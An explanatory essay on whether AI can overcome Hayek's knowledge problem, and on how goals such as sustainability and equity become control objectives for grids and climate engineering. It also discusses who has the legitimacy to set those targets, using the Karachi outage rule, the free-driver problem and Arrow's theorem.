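Economists have argued for a century about whether a central planner could know enough to run an economy. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that it could not. If the state owned every factory, machine and piece of land, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no prices. In one of his examples, a planner considering a new railway might know how much steel and labour it would use and how much transport it would save, but would have no common unit for comparing them. In 1922 Mises added that not even "the greatest genius ever born" could judge the relative importance of so many goods (quoted in Davidson 2024, *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*).

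Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in 1936 that a planning board could set the prices itself. The board would announce a price for each good and tell the managers of state firms to treat it as given. It would then raise the price after a shortage and lower it after a surplus. The government in the example above found its $40 price in the same way.

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planning board could collect the knowledge it needed, because much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for ships that would otherwise sail half empty. By the time a ministry heard about the empty space, the ship would have left. Prices let people respond to facts they never learn. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers use less of it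 without having to know why.

In a final statement published posthumously in 1967, Lange wrote that computers had made the problem easy and that the market was "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell developed that idea in the 1990s. They proposed planning in physical quantities and valuing each product by the labour needed to make it, including the labour in its materials. The core of such a plan is an equation from the economist Wassily Leontief:

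x = Ax + d

where x is the total output of each product, d is what consumers want, and A records how much of each product goes into making the others. Suppose each unit of electricity uses 0.2 units of steel and each unit of steel uses 0.5 units of electricity. If households want 90 units of electricity and no steel, the economy must produce 100 units of electricity and 20 of steel. A real plan would cover millions of products, but each one uses only a small number of others directly, so a computer can solve the equations by repeated approximation.

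The arithmetic is no longer the main dispute. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), a paper that favours automated planning, notes that even opponents accept that computation should not be a problem, but calls the argument about knowledge "still very valid". One difficulty is that the numbers in A record how firms made things when the data were last collected. The computer scientist Spyros Samothrakis, who also favours planning, wrote that tables from 2023 would at best deliver "a perfect 2023 economy" in 2030, according to *AI, analogy, innovation, and commodity power in Spyros Samothrakis’ recent contributions*.

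### Cybersyn and OGAS

Chile's socialist government began Cybersyn in 1971 with the British management theorist Stafford Beer. Factories sent their production figures by telex, a network of teleprinters, to Santiago, where software checked them for unusual changes. When it found one, the factory had some time to fix the problem before the alert went to a higher level. The software raised alarms and people decided what to do, so Cybersyn was an advisory system. The team also built a control room and started work on an economic simulator.

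The telex network was most useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike and officials used it to direct the trucks that were still running. This was a success in supply-chain coordination, but it came from people exchanging messages quickly. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project with much of it unfinished.

The Soviet project was much larger but made less progress. In 1962 the mathematician Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network for economic planning, later known as OGAS. It would have linked a centre in Moscow to about 200 regional centres and thousands of local terminals. The CIA was worried enough to create a task force, according to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*. The Soviet leadership never paid for the full network, which Cosmos Institute says would have cost more than a trillion dollars in today's money. Officials who stood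 to lose control of their data also resisted it. Ministries built separate computer centres instead, many of which couldn't exchange data.

Neither project shows whether Hayek was right, because a coup stopped one and the other was never built as designed. Both do show that a planner needs the cooperation of the organisations that hold the data, which is a problem for any system that would depend on thousands of private firms and nearly 200 governments.

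### Whether AI answers Hayek

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's case against central planning in two ways. AI can capture know-how that used to stay in people's heads by learning from sensors, transcripts and records of how experts work. It can also process far more information than managers at a head office can.

Their model has a head office and N local managers, who might run the cafés in a chain. People work harder to improve something they own, which favours local ownership. But a head office that owns all the cafés can make their decisions fit together. If local knowledge can move to the head office, central ownership is sure to be better when

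λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

Here λ is how many times as much an investment is worth when the head office coordinates it, K is the number of cafés the head office can keep track of, and α is the share of an investment's value that a manager could get without the head office. With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, coordination must make investment about 12 times as valuable if the head office can keep track of only 10 cafés. If AI lets it keep track of all 100, coordination needs to make investment only a little over 20% more valuable.

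The result depends on the assumption that local knowledge can be transferred, which Hayek denied. When Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that it can't, their model favours local ownership.

Their best evidence is from retailing. In 1987 Walmart began connecting its shops to headquarters by satellite, and managers there came to decide what each shop would stock and how much. This shows that computers can centralise decisions in a very large firm. But Walmart buys its goods at prices set in markets, and it can see what its rivals charge. Davidson argues that planning inside a firm works only because outside markets supply those prices. If one system directed all the world's trade, there would be no outside market to supply them.

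In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb doubts that a model of firms can support conclusions about whole economies. Goldfarb also thinks AI could have the opposite effect. A café chain's head office, for example, has know-how in areas such as marketing and supply chains. If AI gives everyone that know-how, a café owner may no longer need the chain. In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, Zou argues that AI greatly strengthens some kinds of planning, including logistics, but that Hayek's argument still holds.

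At least one AI company, Thinking Machines, agrees with Hayek. In a statement quoted by the economics blogger DBx (2026), it described productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately" and said that a centralised intelligence would have the same trouble collecting it as a human planner would.

The claim that machines can't learn unspoken skills has become harder to defend, since driving was once a standard example and Cosmos Institute concedes that self-driving cars now do it well. Its better argument is that some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody takes a risk. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but the company launched the Walkman in 1979, and people turned out to want one. More data on what consumers said would not have helped. An AI system could launch trial products too, but it would then be learning from what customers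 chose to buy, as firms already do.

How much this matters depends on the domain. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) distinguishes who holds the information from who does the computing. In an auction, only the bidders know what the item is worth to them, but one auctioneer works out who wins. Electricity dispatch is similar, with power companies as the bidders and the grid operator as the auctioneer. Climate engineering would need even less private knowledge, because satellites and thermometers can measure most of what a controller uses.

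Hayek's argument is strongest for supply chains, because the useful facts change daily and firms have reasons to hide them. So the case for central control is good for a global aerosol layer, fairly good for a grid and poor for the movement of goods. Joining the three would not improve the information about goods, and errors in that information could then affect decisions about the grid and the aerosol layer.

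### What joint control would gain

Some advocates think the integration is already under way. In *AI for Climate Stabilization*, Hughes (2026) describes AI as becoming "the core operating system for planetary climate stabilization". Hughes estimates that AI could prevent 4.8 to 6.2 billion tonnes of emissions a year by 2030, roughly a tenth of the world's total, and 12.8 billion by 2040. These totals cover many uses that could each work without the others, such as balancing grids, saving energy in factories and finding better materials for capturing carbon. Even if the estimates are right, they support using more AI in each domain but give little evidence on whether to put the domains under one controller.

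The most direct comparison of planning and markets comes from Fernández Salguero's simulation. Its artificial economies have 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The simulation combines unmet needs, inequality, pollution and eight other problems into one score, where lower is better. In the five economies reserved for the final test, the planner averaged 0.11 and the simulated market 0.31. During a disruption to fuel deliveries, the planner left about 8% of essential demand unmet, and the market left 78%.

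Fernández Salguero then explains why this proves very little. The planner could use the table of which sectors supply which, but the firms in the market could not. In one typical economy, 41% of sectors had no firm, so the market could not supply them. The simulation also assumed that the planner never violated people's rights. The paper presents the simulation as a prototype for fairer tests.

Better models may come before a joint controller. According to e-mc2.gr's *Economics has failed on the climate crisis*, the complexity scientist Doyne Farmer, of INET Oxford, wants to simulate the world economy with every company represented individually, for $100 million, which Farmer considers a bargain. The simulation would only make forecasts, and it could help separate controllers as much as a joint one.

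The different speeds of the three domains also limit what joint control could add. A grid that recalculates its dispatch every five minutes does so about 105,000 times a year, while the standard aerosol controller acts once a year. The aerosol layer barely changes between dispatches, so the grid software can treat the day's sunlight as given. The aerosol controller needs only yearly totals from the grid. Cavraro points out that control theory has established methods for loops that run at such different speeds. These methods let engineers design the loops largely separately and pass a few numbers between them.

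A fair test would simulate the same world twice, once with a single controller managing electricity, freight and aerosols, and once with three controllers that shared their forecasts and paid for the harm they caused one another. The difference in cost would be the gain from joint control, and it would have to outweigh the added risk of failures spreading between domains and the political drawbacks of putting so much under one authority. Kebrich and colleagues' results suggest that this gain would be small for solar power. Their energy systems had no influence over the aerosols, but advance information about the dimming was enough to keep the change in cost to half a percent or less.

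## Turning sustainability and equity into a target

Somebody would have to set the goals for grids, freight and aerosols, whether they had one controller or three. Many people would choose sustainability and equity, which a controller can act on only after somebody turns each into a target, a constraint or a term in an objective function. There are several reasonable ways to translate each goal, and these can lead to opposite actions.

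Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, argues that frameworks for responsible AI often skip this step. They commit to values such as "social good" without defining them, and engineers then pick measures with trade-offs nobody has examined.

### Two meanings of sustainability

Economists who favour weak sustainability want total wealth to stay constant or rise. They put a price on everything a society passes on and require that

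p₁ΔK + p₂ΔH + p₃ΔN ≥ 0

where ΔK is the change in buildings and machines, ΔH the change in people's skills, ΔN the change in natural resources, and each p is a price. A country that clears a forest worth $10 billion and uses the proceeds to build ports worth $12 billion passes this test.

Strong sustainability protects particular natural systems, even if a society would gain by using them up. Each system has its own minimum, so a country fails the standard if too little forest remains, even if its ports are excellent. The argument for strong sustainability is that some natural systems have no substitute. Pérez-Ortiz adds that certain ecological functions have absolute limits, which greater efficiency can't remove.

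Both versions leave a difficult choice to whoever writes the formula. Under weak sustainability, they have to put a price on nature, which often has no market. If an economist valued the same forest at $13 billion, the ports would no longer make up for its loss. Under strong sustainability, they have to decide which systems to protect and set a minimum for each. A climate engineering controller under the weak rule could accept damage to the ozone layer in return for a large enough economic gain, but a controller with a minimum for ozone could not.

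Emissions can likewise be limited or traded off against other goals. The carbon price in the example of the coal and gas stations traded them off against cost. A cap of 700 tonnes an hour would instead make each station produce 500 MW. If gas then rose from $40 to $100 per megawatt-hour, coal would be cheaper again even with a carbon price of $17, so that price would no longer hold emissions down. The cap still would, but avoiding the last tonne would cost about $117.

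### Rules for equity

Suppose a grid operator has two plans for the day after a storm. Under plan A, one town gets all the electricity it needs and another gets 40%. Under plan B, both get 65%.

A utilitarian rule selects the plan with the larger total benefit. If benefit is proportional to the share of demand served, that is plan A, by 1.40 to 1.30.

A priority rule gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Engineers often write it as α-fairness, which maximises

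Σ yᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α)

where yᵢ is the share of demand served in place i, and α sets how much priority the worse-off receive. (When α is 1, the formula becomes the sum of the logarithms of yᵢ.) With α at 0, this is the utilitarian rule. In the storm example, plan B overtakes plan A when α passes about 0.74. As α grows without limit, the formula turns into the max-min rule, which makes the worst-served place as well served as possible. *Fairly Wired* (2025) works towards dividing electricity by a refinement called leximin, which helps the worst-off first, then the second worst-off, and so on.

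A sufficiency rule requires that everyone has enough, meaning yᵢ ≥ s for some threshold s. With s at 50%, the rule excludes plan A. With s at 35%, both plans pass, and the operator can choose between them on other grounds.

An equal-share rule leads to plan B. But people can disagree about whether to equalise the total electricity each place loses, the percentage it loses, or the loss per person.

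de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, found versions of all these rules in research on local electricity networks, along with merit rules that give more to members who contribute more. The studies share no common definition of fairness, and de Carvalho and colleagues say it isn't clear what value of α to use. *Fair Aggregation in Virtual Power Plants* (2026) advises regulators to fit both the rule and α to local conditions. That is sensible, but somebody still has to decide how much inequality the local conditions justify.

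### A shortage of 100 megawatt-hours

A grid is 100 MWh short, and the operator can cut power in either of two districts. Residents of the poor district would pay $5,000 per MWh to keep their power, and residents of the rich district would pay $20,000. Over the hours the shortage lasts, the poor district would normally use 200 MWh and the rich one 600 MWh.

| Rule | Cut in poor district | Cut in rich district | Monetary loss |
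|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest monetary loss | 100 MWh | 0 MWh | $500,000 |
| Poor district's losses count fivefold | 0 MWh | 100 MWh | $2,000,000 |
| Equal amounts | 50 MWh | 50 MWh | $1,250,000 |
| Equal percentages | 25 MWh | 75 MWh | $1,625,000 |

The weight of five reverses the decision because it raises the poor district's loss to $25,000 per MWh. The power cut moves from the poor district to the rich one when the weight passes four. The switch is abrupt because the formula counts every megawatt-hour a district loses as equally harmful.

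Economists call the dollar figures in such a formula the value of lost load. Gorman and Callaway (2024) estimated it in *Do notifications affect households’ willingness to pay to avoid power outages?* by asking 2,120 California households what monthly fee they would pay to avoid two 40-hour outages. The answers worked out to between $10,000 and $14,000 per MWh.

How much people would pay depends on their money as well as their need. A poor family may offer little to keep a breathing machine running. *When Do Consumers Lose from Variable Electricity Pricing?* (2025) similarly argues that when higher prices make poor households cut back on heating and cooling, the harm to their health can exceed what their willingness to pay shows. But in Gorman and Callaway's survey, wealthier households offered slightly less, if anything, so the fourfold gap between the two districts is an assumption and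 not a typical finding.

Using one value for everybody would remove that gap, so the software in the example would have no financial reason to cut one district rather than the other. Great Britain used a single value, according to Electricity North West's *VoLL 2 Customer Survey (Multiplier Effect) Key Findings Report* (2020).

Valuing lost power equally for every customer can still leave some places much worse off. In *Restoring Power Fairly*, Mao, Mehrani and colleagues (2026) simulated a local network with six broken lines, valuing lost power at $2,000 per MWh for every customer. The cheapest repair plan left one area without power for 17 hours. That area used little electricity and had no generators of its own, so repairs elsewhere restored more power sooner. The max-min rule cut its blackout to 10 hours and doubled the share of the day's demand served at the worst-off location, from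 29% to 58%. It also raised total cost by 52% and reduced the electricity delivered over the day by about 6%.

### Weighing the future

Climate policy also has to weigh people alive now against people who will live later. Economists do this with a discount rate, which shrinks future costs and benefits. A standard formula is

r = δ + ηg

where r is the discount rate and g is the yearly growth in consumption per person. The term δ discounts people's wellbeing just because it comes later. The term η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

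The best-known dispute over these numbers began in 2006, when the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of climate change for the British government. Stern set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, preferred a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2. With growth of 2%, that gives 5.5%.

Damage of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's discount rate and about $4,700 at Nordhaus's. The choice of rate would also affect a controller's decision about whether to start aerosol cooling. The controller would count the damage from a possible sudden stop in 75 years at 35% of its full size with Stern's rate and at 2% with Nordhaus's.

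Stern argued that people's wellbeing should not count for less because of when they are born, and included the 0.1% only because humanity might not survive. Nordhaus replied that the discount rate should match the returns people earn on investments. If other investments return 5.5%, a society that invests in a climate project returning 1.4% leaves its descendants poorer than if it had invested elsewhere. One objection is that market returns reflect the choices of people alive today, and today's investors may never pass the money on to the people the climate harms.

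When Nordhaus used discounting close to Stern's in his own model, the optimal carbon price rose roughly tenfold, even though the climate science in the model had not changed.

### Weighing regions

The value of η also affects how a model compares rich and poor regions. Suppose people consume $50,000 a year in one region and $5,000 in another. An extra dollar does ten times as much good in the poorer region if η is 1, and a hundred times as much if η is 2.

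A model that maximised total wellbeing would therefore recommend moving huge sums from rich regions to poor ones. Many climate economists didn't want their models to become plans for redistributing the world's income, so they added Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi. Each region's wellbeing gets a weight proportional to

c^η

where c is its consumption per person. With η at 1, the richer region's wellbeing counts ten times as much, which exactly cancels the greater value of a dollar in the poorer region. A dollar then counts the same everywhere, and moving money between regions no longer improves the score. Nordhaus's regional climate model, RICE, has used weights of this kind.

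Suppose a pattern of aerosol injection saves the rich region $2 million and costs the poor region $1 million, and nobody compensates the losers. With Negishi weights, the model counts this as a net gain of $1 million. Without the weights and with η set to 1, the poor region's welfare loss is five times the rich region's welfare gain.

Economists who use the weights can argue that a climate model should find efficient climate policy and leave redistribution to taxes and foreign aid. This argument is strongest if the redistribution actually happens. Another objection is that such models are inconsistent, because they let the value of a dollar fall as people get richer over time, which reduces what people today owe to richer future generations, but cancel the same effect between rich and poor people alive today.

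### When a measure defeats its purpose

Even people who agree on a goal usually can't measure it directly, so they give the controller a measurable proxy to optimise. Improving the proxy may not advance the goal.

The aerosol program that Quan and colleagues trained may be an example. It left the tropics too cool and the poles too warm. Its reward function penalized temperature errors by their size but not their sign, so it treated 1 °C too cold the same as 1 °C too warm.

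A simple example shows how this kind of score can favour such a result. Three bands of equal area are 2 °C (the tropics), 3 °C and 4 °C (the poles) too warm, and an aerosol layer cools them all equally. The average error is smallest with 3 °C of cooling, which leaves the tropics 1 °C too cold and the poles 1 °C too warm. If each degree of overcooling counted three times as much as a degree of excess warmth, the best amount would be 2 °C, which would leave the tropics at their target and the poles 2 °C too warm.

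Quan and colleagues say only that the reward plausibly explains their result. The best constant aerosol layer left the same pattern, which is common in simulations that dim sunlight, so physics may explain much of it.

The reward also averaged temperature and net rainfall around each circle of latitude before calculating the error. Mexico and India share some latitudes, so extra rain in one could cancel out a drought in the other, and the program would lose no points for either.

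Measures of equality can mislead too. Jain's index, which is common in research on electricity networks, is

(Σuᵢ)² / (N × Σuᵢ²)

where uᵢ is what each of N places receives, and 1 is a perfect score. Two towns that each get 50% of the power they need score 1. If they get 100% and 80%, they score only 0.988, although both are far better off.

People often use efficiency as a stand-in for sustainability. Pérez-Ortiz cites research in which self-driving technology cut a vehicle's operating emissions by 21% on average. But easier travel encourages people to travel more. With manufacturing, infrastructure and the extra travel included, self-driving electric cars may cause about 8% more greenhouse gas emissions than ordinary electric cars.

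### Karachi's outage rule

K-Electric, the private company that supplies Karachi in Pakistan, loses a lot of electricity to theft and unpaid bills. In 2010 it began to set outages according to the losses on each feeder, the line that supplies a neighbourhood. The rule needed no AI. *Do Reward and Reprimand Policies Work in Reducing Electricity Distribution Losses?* (Ali, Gaibulloev and Younas, 2018), a preliminary paper, gives its original thresholds.

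| Share of electricity lost on the feeder | Planned outage per day |
|---|---|
| Below 25% | None |
| 25–35% | 3 hours |
| 35–50% | 6 hours |
| Above 50% | 7.5 hours |

Every quarter, the company compared the past year's losses with these thresholds and adjusted the outages, so the rule was a control loop. Ali and colleagues estimate that each extra hour of outage a day cut losses, the rule's own measure, by about 6.6%, although using one of their methods, they found that average losses rose near the higher thresholds.

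The harm fell mainly on poorer people. A 2018 study cited in *Constructing electricity as entitlement* (Haider and Javed, 2023) found that low-income neighbourhoods had about eight hours of outages a day, compared with four in higher-income ones. In Lahore, where a state company supplies electricity, Haider and Javed found almost no difference in outages between income groups, even though over 20% of the poorest households they surveyed had missed at least one payment. The two cities differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the rule caused the whole gap. But a rule that ties outages to unpaid bills will tend to cause more outages in places where people struggle to pay.

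According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, K-Electric told the regulator that the country's economic problems had made customers less likely to pay, which worsened the losses recorded on its feeders. Under the rule, higher losses can mean longer outages, so a recession could also lengthen outages for the people it makes poorer.

The rule also cut off customers who paid, because the company switched off everyone on a feeder together, and an average feeder in Ali and colleagues' data had about 2,500 customers. *Fairly Wired* notes the same weakness in research on power cuts, where rules that look reasonable for an area are often unfair to households within it. Daily Maverick (2025) reported that in Soweto, South Africa, cuts meant to prevent overloading also reach customers who pay in advance.

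K-Electric defends the rule by pointing out that the government approved it in the 2013 national power policy, that several areas have moved from high to low losses, and that over 75% of feeders have no planned outages, according to Dawn's *Punishing entire areas for crime of a few*. But that percentage counts feeders, not people. Bhutta (2026), in *NEPRA orders K-Electric to end load-shedding*, cites the regulator's figures that the feeders with the highest losses served about 1.18 million customers and averaged more than 12 hours of outages a day.

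In September 2026 the regulator, NEPRA, banned K-Electric from cutting off whole feeders because of their losses. It told the company to disconnect individual defaulters and thieves instead, and to install cables that are harder to tap. Ahmad, Ali and colleagues (2022) had already found that such cables reduced Karachi's losses and increased revenue. So the company could try to reduce losses without cutting off customers who paid.

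### Limits, menus and learned values

Hard constraints are one way to stop an optimiser from sacrificing a group of people. *Equitable Networked Microgrid Topology Reconfiguration for Wildfire Risk Mitigation* (2024) limits each block of customers to a set share of all power cuts, for example 20%. In the 100 MWh shortage, a cap of 60% would leave the poor district with 60 MWh of cuts and the rich one with 40 MWh, and the monetary loss would be $1.1 million.

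Whoever chooses the cap still has to consider cost. Moving one more megawatt-hour of cuts to the rich district would add $15,000 to the loss, which is the cap's shadow price. Constraints can also conflict. With a 20% cap, the two districts could absorb only 40 of the 100 MWh, so no plan would be allowed. A climate controller with strict limits on both temperature and rainfall might have the same problem. The operator then needs a separate rule for which limit to relax.

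Another approach is to show decision-makers several objectives side by side instead of combining them into one score. This can expose a plan that is worse than another on some objectives and better on none. In Mao and colleagues' simulation, a priority rule with α set to 2 raised costs by 88%. A different plan raised costs by 76.5%, served the worst-off location just as well, and gave better protection to places with high vulnerability scores (which the researchers had generated at random).

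The max-min plan raised costs by only 52% but protected the vulnerable places less well. Choosing between the plans requires a judgment about whether the extra protection is worth the money. Adding objectives makes the choice harder because more plans are unbeaten, meaning that no other plan is better on every objective. If 100 plans have random, unrelated scores, about five will be unbeaten on two objectives and about 14 on three. Whoever designs the display also decides which objectives to leave out.

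A controller could instead learn its objective from people. They might compare pairs of outcomes and pick the one they prefer in each, and a program would then find the weights that best predict their choices. Nobody would have to name a value for α, and the choices may reveal concerns that the engineers missed.

But the result depends on who answers. In the shortage example, suppose people in the rich district would give the poor district's losses a weight of 2, and people in the poor district would say 7. If the survey includes equal numbers from each, the average is 4.5 and the rich district is cut off. With two respondents from the rich district for every one from the poor district, the average drops to 3.7 and the poor district is cut off instead. Taking the median or holding a vote could change the result again, and choosing among these methods is partly a question of who has the authority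 to decide.

Learning from what people do, instead of what they say, also has problems. Social media companies rank posts partly by clicks and shares, on the assumption that people want what they click on. Pérez-Ortiz cites an audit of Twitter, now X, which found that users did not prefer the political posts its algorithm selected for them. Similarly, a program that learned from electricity use might infer that a family in a cold house likes the cold. Many of the people affected by climate decisions are not yet born, so a program can learn from neither their answers nor their behaviour.

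## Who has the right to set the target

For sixteen years K-Electric could decide which neighbourhoods of Karachi lost electricity, because it controlled the switches. The regulator could end that practice in September 2026 because the law allowed it to. The company had the power to make the system pursue a target, but the regulator had the right to set one. Political philosophers call that right legitimacy, which means that people had good reason to accept the regulator's decision even if they would have preferred another.

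The power to set a target doesn't always come with the right to set it. A hacker who takes over a grid's control room has only the power, while a regulator whose orders a company ignores has only the right. A few governments could have the power to engineer the climate by the middle of the century, but nobody has an agreed right to use it.

### Tariffs, hearings and courts

Most grids already have a legal procedure for setting targets. In the United States, federal law requires wholesale electricity prices to be "just and reasonable". An operator such as PJM writes its rules into a tariff, a binding legal document, and must normally give the federal regulator 60 days' notice before changing them. Anyone with a stake in the change can object. The regulator must explain its decision, and the losing side can ask it to reconsider and then go to court. State commissions hold hearings on what households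 pay.

These procedures don't guarantee fair rules. A factory owner can afford lawyers and economists for a case that lasts months, while most households can't. But people who dislike a grid's target know which office to write to and which court can overrule that office.

The procedure depends on a national legislature, which creates the regulator and gives it the power to fine companies. No world legislature exists to do this for the climate, and a country can usually leave a treaty. The procedure also depends on the grid having a list of customers, whereas an aerosol layer would affect everyone, including people not yet born.

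Complaints about climate engineering would also be much harder to settle than complaints about electricity. A meter shows when a customer lost power, and a company can refund an unfair charge. A farmer who blamed aerosols for a drought might need decades of rainfall records to prove it, and nobody could give back the lost harvests. Poulin lists compensation for such damage among the open questions.

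### The free driver

Climate policy usually suffers from free riding. Cutting emissions is expensive and everyone shares the benefit, so each country would like the others to do it. In 2015 the economist Martin Weitzman described the opposite problem. Aerosol cooling might be so cheap that one country, which he called a "free driver", could pay for all of it and impose the result on the rest of the world.

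Suppose three countries want 0, 1 and 2 °C of cooling. If each can act alone and the cost is negligible, the third country cools the Earth by 2 °C, and the others cannot remove the aerosol it releases. A majority vote gives 1 °C, because two countries prefer it to no cooling and two prefer it to 2 °C. If every country must agree, the first vetoes any cooling.

The table shows total harm, with one point for each degree of cooling that a country wants but doesn't get. The last two columns differ in how they count unwanted cooling.

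| How the countries decide | Cooling | Harm if unwanted cooling counts the same | Harm if it counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each may act alone | 2 °C | 3 | 9 |
| Majority vote | 1 °C | 2 | 4 |
| Unanimity | 0 °C | 3 | 3 |

Weitzman proposed requiring a supermajority. If a degree of unwanted cooling does k times as much harm as a degree of missing cooling, more cooling does more good than harm when the share of countries that want it is above

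k / (1 + k)

When k is 1, that share is a half, so an ordinary majority is enough. When k is 3, it is three quarters. With only three countries that means all of them, which matches the table, where no cooling does the least harm in that case. But someone still has to estimate k, so a dispute over the temperature could become one over the size of the majority.

The result also depends on who gets a vote. If most of the world's people lived in the country that wanted no cooling, a vote by population would give 0 °C instead of 1 °C. A unanimity rule favors the status quo. It gives 0 °C if no one has started cooling, but if a free driver had already cooled the Earth by 2 °C, that country could veto any reduction.

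### Counter-cooling

A country that wanted less cooling might be able to cancel it, for example by releasing a powerful but short-lived greenhouse gas. In theory, this threat would make countries cooperate, because nobody would start cooling the Earth if it led to a wasteful contest. An article from the London School of Economics describes a game that tests this idea, in which two countries that may want different temperatures first decide whether to join a treaty.

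Suppose one country wants 2 °C of cooling and another wants none. Each country's loss is the square of the difference between the temperature it wants and the actual temperature, plus half the square of the cooling or warming it produces. If they act separately, they settle where neither can reduce its loss by changing only its own effort. The first produces 2.4 °C of cooling, the second produces 1.6 °C of warming, and the Earth cools by 0.8 °C. Their losses are about 4.3 and 1.9.

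If neither country had done anything, the losses would have been 4 and 0. If they had agreed on 1 °C of cooling and the first country had paid for it, the losses would have been 1.5 and 1. A treaty fixing either outcome would leave both countries better off than the contest does.

That gives them a reason to negotiate but doesn't ensure they will succeed. Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz published the full version of the game in 2019 and found that counter-cooling prevented the free driver from getting its way. The game ended in a treaty to cool together, a treaty to do nothing, or a contest like the one above, depending on how much the countries' wishes differed.

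Governments could also respond without altering the climate themselves. SRM360 mentions economic sanctions, diplomatic isolation and perhaps military strikes against a country that began climate engineering without telling anyone.

### Three crisis exercises

People role-playing governments have found it just as hard to agree. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports on three two-day crisis simulations, which ARIA funded and Danielle Young of the University of Leeds led. The 35 participants were academics, policy experts, practitioners and members of civil society groups. They played governments and other actors, each with its own aims and limits on what it could accept, in a world with today's political tensions.

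The players did not agree on a framework for governing stratospheric aerosol injection in any of the three exercises. Sovereignty and competition between states drove the negotiations more than the climate did. Players also kept the line between research and deployment unclear to protect experiments at home. They often overlooked the scientists in the room, particularly early on, and misinformation made agreement harder. Countries that couldn't produce or check evidence themselves were at a disadvantage throughout.

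The exercises can't show how likely real negotiations are to fail. Even if they had been a random sample of such talks, three failures out of three would be statistically compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. The players weren't ministers, and they had two days where real governments would have years. The design also mattered. According to BISA's *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026), a conference abstract by the team, players in many simulations are asked to find the best solution, whereas these exercises were open-ended and meant to find the points at which governance might fail.

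Role-play is better at showing how something could go wrong. A treaty lawyer might not have predicted that governments would find a vague definition of "research" useful, and anyone drafting a real agreement can now try to define the word more precisely. ARIA also names shared research principles and better monitoring as possible places to start. That is plausible, but ARIA funds research into climate cooling, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

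### Who could afford it

Rogue private actors may be less of a danger than the low price of cooling the planet suggests. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Harvard's Salata Institute, November 2026) reports a researcher's finding that they are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature.

Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) give reasons to expect this in an earlier paper, *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* They considered a programme that would make the world 1 °C cooler by 2050 than it would otherwise be. They don't recommend it, because it would cool the Earth by about half a degree a decade, more than twice as fast as it is now warming. It would cost tens of billions of dollars a year, which major economies could afford, and perhaps the richest companies and individuals could too.

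However, a billionaire who could afford the programme might still find no company willing to build the aircraft. The programme would need about a hundred to several hundred aircraft of a kind that doesn't yet exist, and only a small number of aerospace firms could design them. Those firms depend on their home governments for political support and orders, so they would be very unlikely to build the fleet against a government's wishes.

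That leaves about ten countries with the technical ability: the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Horton and his co-authors think only the United States and China could go ahead against strong opposition. They say it is impossible to know in the abstract whether either could stop the other.

They support this with Cold War disputes over Antarctica, space experiments and nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The nuclear case also shows the limits of what two superpowers can control. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop atmospheric tests, but France continued until 1974 and China until 1980.

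Smaller actors might also choose a different kind of programme. According to SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*, modified versions of existing aircraft could release particles over the poles, where they wouldn't have to fly as high. In *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, Reynolds and Wagner explored whether private groups could cool the Earth with large numbers of small balloons. But the programme that Horton and colleagues studied would need at least a million tonnes of sulphur every year, and Make Sunsets' balloons had released only a fraction of a tonne by 2025.

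The free-driver problem probably involves only a few powerful states, at least for fast cooling of the whole planet. This makes negotiations simpler, because fewer governments have to restrain themselves, but most of the world would have little power over the result.

### Arrow's theorem

If those states did agree to share the decision, they would need a rule for combining their wishes. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that rules of one broad kind always have a flaw. Take at least three options and a finite group of at least two voters, each of whom ranks all the options, with ties allowed. No rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a group ranking that is complete and consistent (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z) while also meeting these conditions:

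- If every voter ranks x above y, the group does too.
- How the group ranks x against y depends only on how each voter ranks x against y.
- No single voter's strict preferences always become the group's.

Majority voting can produce inconsistent preferences. Suppose one country ranks the three amounts of cooling 0, 1, 2 from best to worst, and a second ranks them 1, 2, 0. A third wants a complete remedy or none, so it ranks them 2, 0, 1. Two countries prefer 0 to 1, two prefer 1 to 2, and two prefer 2 to 0, so whichever amount they choose, a majority would prefer another.

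Some votes avoid this problem. In the free-driver example, each country liked an option less the further it was from its favourite. When all voters rank options this way along a single line, and their number is odd, majority voting gives a consistent ranking and the middle voter's favourite wins. Arrow's theorem still holds, because it requires a rule to work for every set of rankings, including those that don't fit this pattern.

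Cases where every option can be outvoted by another become more common when countries have to choose several things at once. The standard aerosol controller has three temperature targets, and people also care about rainfall. Three countries' favourite combinations of temperature and rainfall can be drawn as the corners of a triangle, with each country preferring whatever is closest to its own corner. For any compromise inside the triangle, two of the countries would prefer a point nearer the side between them. They can outvote the third, but then a different pair can outvote that choice, and so on. A chair who set the order of the votes could therefore greatly influence the climate.

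Arrow's theorem also covers only rules based on rankings. A rule based on how much each country would gain or lose could avoid its result. But then somebody would have to decide how a lost harvest in one country compares with a heatwave in another, which is the dispute over equity weights again.

### Engineers and companies

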